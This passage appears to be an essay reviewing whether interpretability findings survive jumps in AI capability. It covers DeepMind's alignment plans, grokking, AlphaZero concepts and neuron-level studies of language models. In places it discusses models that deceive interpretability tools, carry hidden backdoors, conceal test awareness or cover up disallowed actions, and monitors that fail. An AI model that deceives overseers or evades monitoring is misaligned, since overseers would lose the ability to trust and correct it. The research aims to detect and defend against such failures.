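Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team, replied that she counts generalizing goals correctly as part of preserving them, and agreed that this is a significant challenge. She expects that a model sufficiently committed to helping people would ask them for feedback when its concepts change. Another reply conceded that the plan ignores the problem by assuming a goal-aligned model at the start. Krakovna's answer works only if the model still wants feedback after its concepts change and people understand what it is asking, which they may not if the new concepts are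 hard to translate.

Another 2022 post, *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, is bolder and calls the turn a good thing. It argues that people need to align only a system slightly more capable than themselves, because after the turn the system will defend its goals. Without the turn, gradient descent could keep changing an AI's goals all the way to superintelligence. The post acknowledges that interpretability techniques would fail if a deceptive model could fool them.

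The post's main evidence is that human values survived the human version of the sharp left turn. Commenters disagreed about this. One argued that people 500 years ago, who burned cats alive for entertainment, would have run the galaxy very differently from people today. Another thought both groups would mostly agree after enough reflection. The post's author later became less confident in the claim.

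### How far the team agreed with Yudkowsky

Eight members of the team also gave their opinions on Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Among items 25 to 33, which concern interpretability, they agreed most with item 28, that a powerful AI will consider options that people cannot foresee. They were most divided over item 30, that no plan people can check is powerful enough to save the world; item 32, that imitating human text is either too weak or unsafe; and item 33, on alien concepts.

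The comments on item 33 range from agreement, at least for highly intelligent AI, to disagreement on the grounds that Wentworth's natural abstractions probably exist. One respondent said too little was known about neural networks to decide. The team that wrote the plan therefore did not agree on the claim that matters most for whether interpretability findings survive a jump in capability.

Respondents mostly accepted item 26, that seeing a dangerous plan does not by itself show how to build a safer system, but several thought interpretability was more useful than the item implied. One wrote that conclusive evidence that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would "massively" change the situation. Another hoped that developers could use interpretability while supervising training, to avoid ever producing the dangerous model. On item 31, that an AI's behaviour cannot settle whether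 it is deceiving people, one respondent answered that with interpretability, researchers need not rely on behaviour alone.

Some respondents also doubted that a jump was coming. One disagreed with an item because it relied on the sharp left turn, which "doesn't seem that likely to me". Another thought the fast capability gains that Soares forecasts were unlikely, but agreed that they would break many of the conditions alignment depends on. The survey could not record such views well, because respondents gave a single rating and often agreed with a statement but not with its implications for risk.

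Krakovna later reviewed the team's three claims and still endorsed the breakdown, but she had come to see the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat that researchers largely agreed on. The broader threat requires capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene, but it does not require a sudden or simultaneous jump. It also requires only a weaker form of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail in some way on more powerful systems, for example because interpretability misses deceptive reasoning. She expects that most such failures would not mean the techniques were fundamentally inadequate for the transition. A tool that misses one deception may only need improvement, whereas Soares expected whole tools to stop working.

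### What DeepMind assumed by 2025

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for Google DeepMind that depends on no large jump occurring. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI takes over much of the research. The plan allows for occasional surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general.

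They support this assumption with studies of how capabilities have grown. One study predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Larger jumps occur on individual tasks, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy. In the two they describe, the jump came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in the computing power used for training.

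How researchers measure performance can also make smooth progress look sudden. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Shah and colleagues grant that people often care about finishing the task, so better measurements do not make such jumps harmless. But such a jump may need only a modest change inside the network, which interpretability findings could easily survive.

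The plan leaves out the possibility closest to the one Soares describes, that a model might reason so powerfully after training that it improves its own concepts, and that its goals might drift as a result. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this could undo any safety that came from training. They set it aside because they judged, in April 2025, that models were still far too weak at learning new things on the spot, and they advise developers to keep checking whether that remains true. They also cover concepts that people cannot easily understand, and hope that AI assistants can explain these to human supervisors, at least when the AI is only moderately more capable than people.

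Interpretability has a smaller role in the plan than it did in 2022. Shah and colleagues call it "still quite nascent" and say that it could not yet expose a misaligned model that was trying to look aligned, which the decision tree required it to do. They treat it as a possible way to strengthen other defences. Developers would first try to train an aligned model, then limit and monitor what it can do in case they had failed, as a company might with an employee it does not trust. The plan still relies on aligned models, but now they would help to design and align their successors.

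Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, defended the continuity assumption in an interview that Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Speaking for himself, Shah called an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next "pretty unlikely". He expects an eventual explosion in AI research to take years, and thinks the AI labour that speeds up capabilities could also speed up alignment research. If so, researchers might be able to adapt their tools fast enough even when progress is very quick, though companies would have to devote computing power to that work.

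Shah is not much reassured by how well alignment methods work on current models. He became worried about AI because future systems might reason in alien ways that people cannot follow, and he did not think existing systems did so yet. He expects researchers to make progress on interpretability before systems reason that way. Even so, AI will at some point become powerful enough to take over, and a misaligned system might behave well until then, so safety techniques must keep working across that threshold even if capabilities grow smoothly.

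He also told 80,000 Hours that a model's tendency to do harm can change far more between versions than its capabilities do, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Google DeepMind therefore tests for some harmful tendencies before every launch. For the same reason, researchers can infer little about the next model from interpretability evidence that the current one is not deceptive. They would have to check again even if the next model were hardly more capable.

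## Interpretability on networks that gained new abilities

Several experiments on real networks provide evidence on whether interpretability findings still hold, and methods still work, after a network gains new abilities, although researchers ran most of them to answer other questions.

### A sudden jump in a small network

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, quite abruptly, starts getting new ones right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a tiny transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113, like hours on a clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on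 them climbed to nearly 100%.

From the outside, this looks like the sudden phase transition in the DeepMind team's claim 1b. Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening inside. The finished network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. To score a possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest when c is right. A single wave of this kind hardly separates the answers, since the closest wrong one scores 99.8% as high. The network therefore adds up waves for five values of k, and these all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it slightly improved.

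They then examined the network earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes it only memorized and did not use the five frequencies. The circular method formed between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network's error stayed flat on both the examples it had trained on and new ones. The researchers detected the change because removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, even on memorized examples. Then a part of the training procedure that favours small numbers in the network removed the memorized answers, and accuracy jumped only after that. A follow-up, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), reports that noise from the memorized answers had been obscuring the new method.

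This is encouraging for Christiano's step-by-step scheme, because a network's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change inside it. But an early finding would have gone out of date. A researcher who examined the network after 1,000 passes would have correctly concluded that it memorizes. That conclusion would then have become less and less true, and test scores would not have shown this for more than 8,000 passes.

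The method still worked, but only in hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues chose what to measure after reverse-engineering the finished network. They could not predict when the jump would come. Their measures took a lot of manual work and apply only to small networks on this one task.

Another network may solve the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier research in which transformers learned to do modular addition with either of two algorithms, nicknamed Clock and Pizza. *A Toy Model of Universality* extends the original analysis to other mathematical operations, but the Fourier transforms that revealed the waves are specific to modular addition.

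### Unfamiliar concepts in a superhuman chess program

People understand modular addition, so grokking cannot test Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thoughts are alien. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, is a better test. It trained on no human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what emerged inside it during training. Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions would predict this result.

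Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that people do not share. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero picks a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction v in its internal activity that scored at least as high at every step t of the chosen line:

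v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t),

where z⁺ is the activity on the chosen line and z⁻ the activity on a rejected one. Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest entries in total, which keeps most entries at zero.

The labels came from AlphaZero's own choices, so nobody had to label the positions or know the concept in advance. This partly answers the problem of the first topologist.

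The researchers then filtered the candidates by trying to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the players may have learned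 only to expect odd-looking moves. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, which could have helped to distinguish this from learning the concepts.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but would have been lost without that pawn move. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but AlphaZero combined it with other ideas in a new way. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with other puzzles for the same concept.

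So humans can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows, which counts against the most extreme reading of "utterly alien". This does not show that they can learn most of it, because the study filtered for concepts that could be taught and searched only among those that AlphaZero encodes as a single direction. The grandmasters also learned to find better moves without anyone being able to say exactly what they had learned. That may be enough to improve at chess, but a safety team would need to know what a concept means before deciding whether it is dangerous. In chess, AlphaZero's moves can also serve as the correct answers because they are better than a human's, but there is nothing comparable for an AI's intentions.

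Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report more discouraging results from a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They fitted probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes alien as it gets better at chess. However, they compared layers of one network, not a weaker network with a stronger one. The last layers have to choose a move, and may discard information they no longer need.

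Their other test bears more directly on whether probes keep working. They moved from ordinary chess to Chess960, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces but keeps the same strategic ideas. The average accuracy of their best type of probe across the six concepts fell from 82% to 74%. Fitting new probes on Chess960 positions did not restore the accuracy, which averaged 72%, though the researchers had only 40 labelled Chess960 positions per concept. The network also plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur level, so the probes may have done worse because there was less for them to find.

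### Dictionaries and neurons in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they have more reason than AlphaZero to use human concepts. The difficulty has been separating those concepts. Many researchers came to believe that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons, an idea known as superposition. They built sparse autoencoders to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a list of numbers x, the activity at one point in the model, into a much longer list f of "features", then tries to rebuild x from f. In a common version, training minimizes

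‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalizes mistakes in rebuilding and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. If this works, only a few features are active at a time, and people can label each by looking at the texts that activate it. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists topics, entities and linguistic properties among the features that researchers have found.

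These labels apply to only one network, because each feature is a direction in that network's activity, and a network with a different number of neurons has a different space of directions. Anthropic published results on a small one-layer model in 2023. When it moved to its production models, it used the same method but had to train new autoencoders to get a new dictionary of features.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the dictionaries were unnecessary. The paper estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job, but better tools and newer models seem to account for much of the difference.

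A change of architecture can make a network much easier to interpret, though Pope expected such changes to break interpretability methods. Cammarata could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition model. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

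Cammarata also trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. A finding from the small model would be too coarse for the large one, but a researcher could still see how the two models are related. This change is much milder than the one Soares fears, though recognizing pictures requires few concepts that people lack.

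Larger language models give researchers more neurons to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This fits the claim in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that interpretability may improve and still fall behind. The increase matters less if AI can describe neurons automatically, as it did in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

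Work from Anthropic's fellows programme supports part of Cammarata's case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but contributes the name John in both cases, for John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

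Those results concern a single model at a time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* comes closer to testing whether findings transfer from one model to another. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model, one given further training, with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuning had given some models a hidden backdoor and made others misbehave broadly. They found that fine-tuning mostly reused what the neurons already did, and that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Old findings about neurons could therefore stay useful when a model's behaviour changes.

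Shone and Dunlap also warn about judging models by their behaviour. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model with hidden knowledge could regain the ability without learning any new concept, and earlier interpretability findings might well survive that jump. But fine-tuning usually changes a network far less than training a more capable successor does, and Shone and Dunlap mostly studied new behaviour, not new abilities.

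### Translating activity into English

Anthropic has also developed a tool that resembles ARC's reporter. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to read, one to describe the model's internal activity in English and the other to rebuild the activity from that description. Both earn a reward when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

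The researchers did this for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the descriptions became more informative over training for all three. This is the clearest example here of a method that carries over between generations of production models after refitting. The translator starts as a copy of the model and so has the model's abilities from the start, which partly answers Soares's worry that a reporter would fall behind. But this also makes it as hard to understand as the model, which is Wentworth's complaint about Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla.

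The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activity and does not directly reward truth, so a description can score well even if a human reader would misunderstand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important results with other methods. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is an important discovery about a production model, but it involves a concept people already have.

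Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey gives practical reasons for wanting reliable tools soon. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and investigators need to know why AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

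Google DeepMind's interpretability team, under Nanda, had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help solve. Both companies now focus less on building a full set of findings about a model and more on methods that give useful answers about the current one. A change of model does less harm to this approach if researchers can refit the methods in time.

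None of these studies fitted a tool to one model and then tested the unchanged tool on a much more capable successor. Nor did any measure how long refitting takes after a large gain in ability, which matters most in Bensinger's milder version of the argument. The addition network made a sudden jump, but to a concept people already knew. AlphaZero had unfamiliar concepts, but Schut and colleagues extracted them after its training had finished. None of the studies followed a model that invents new concepts after training and keeps them in external notes. Outside researchers cannot easily fill these gaps, because the most capable models belong to companies that do not publish their designs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the recent work on neurons to apply to those models, but says that nobody outside the companies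 knows.
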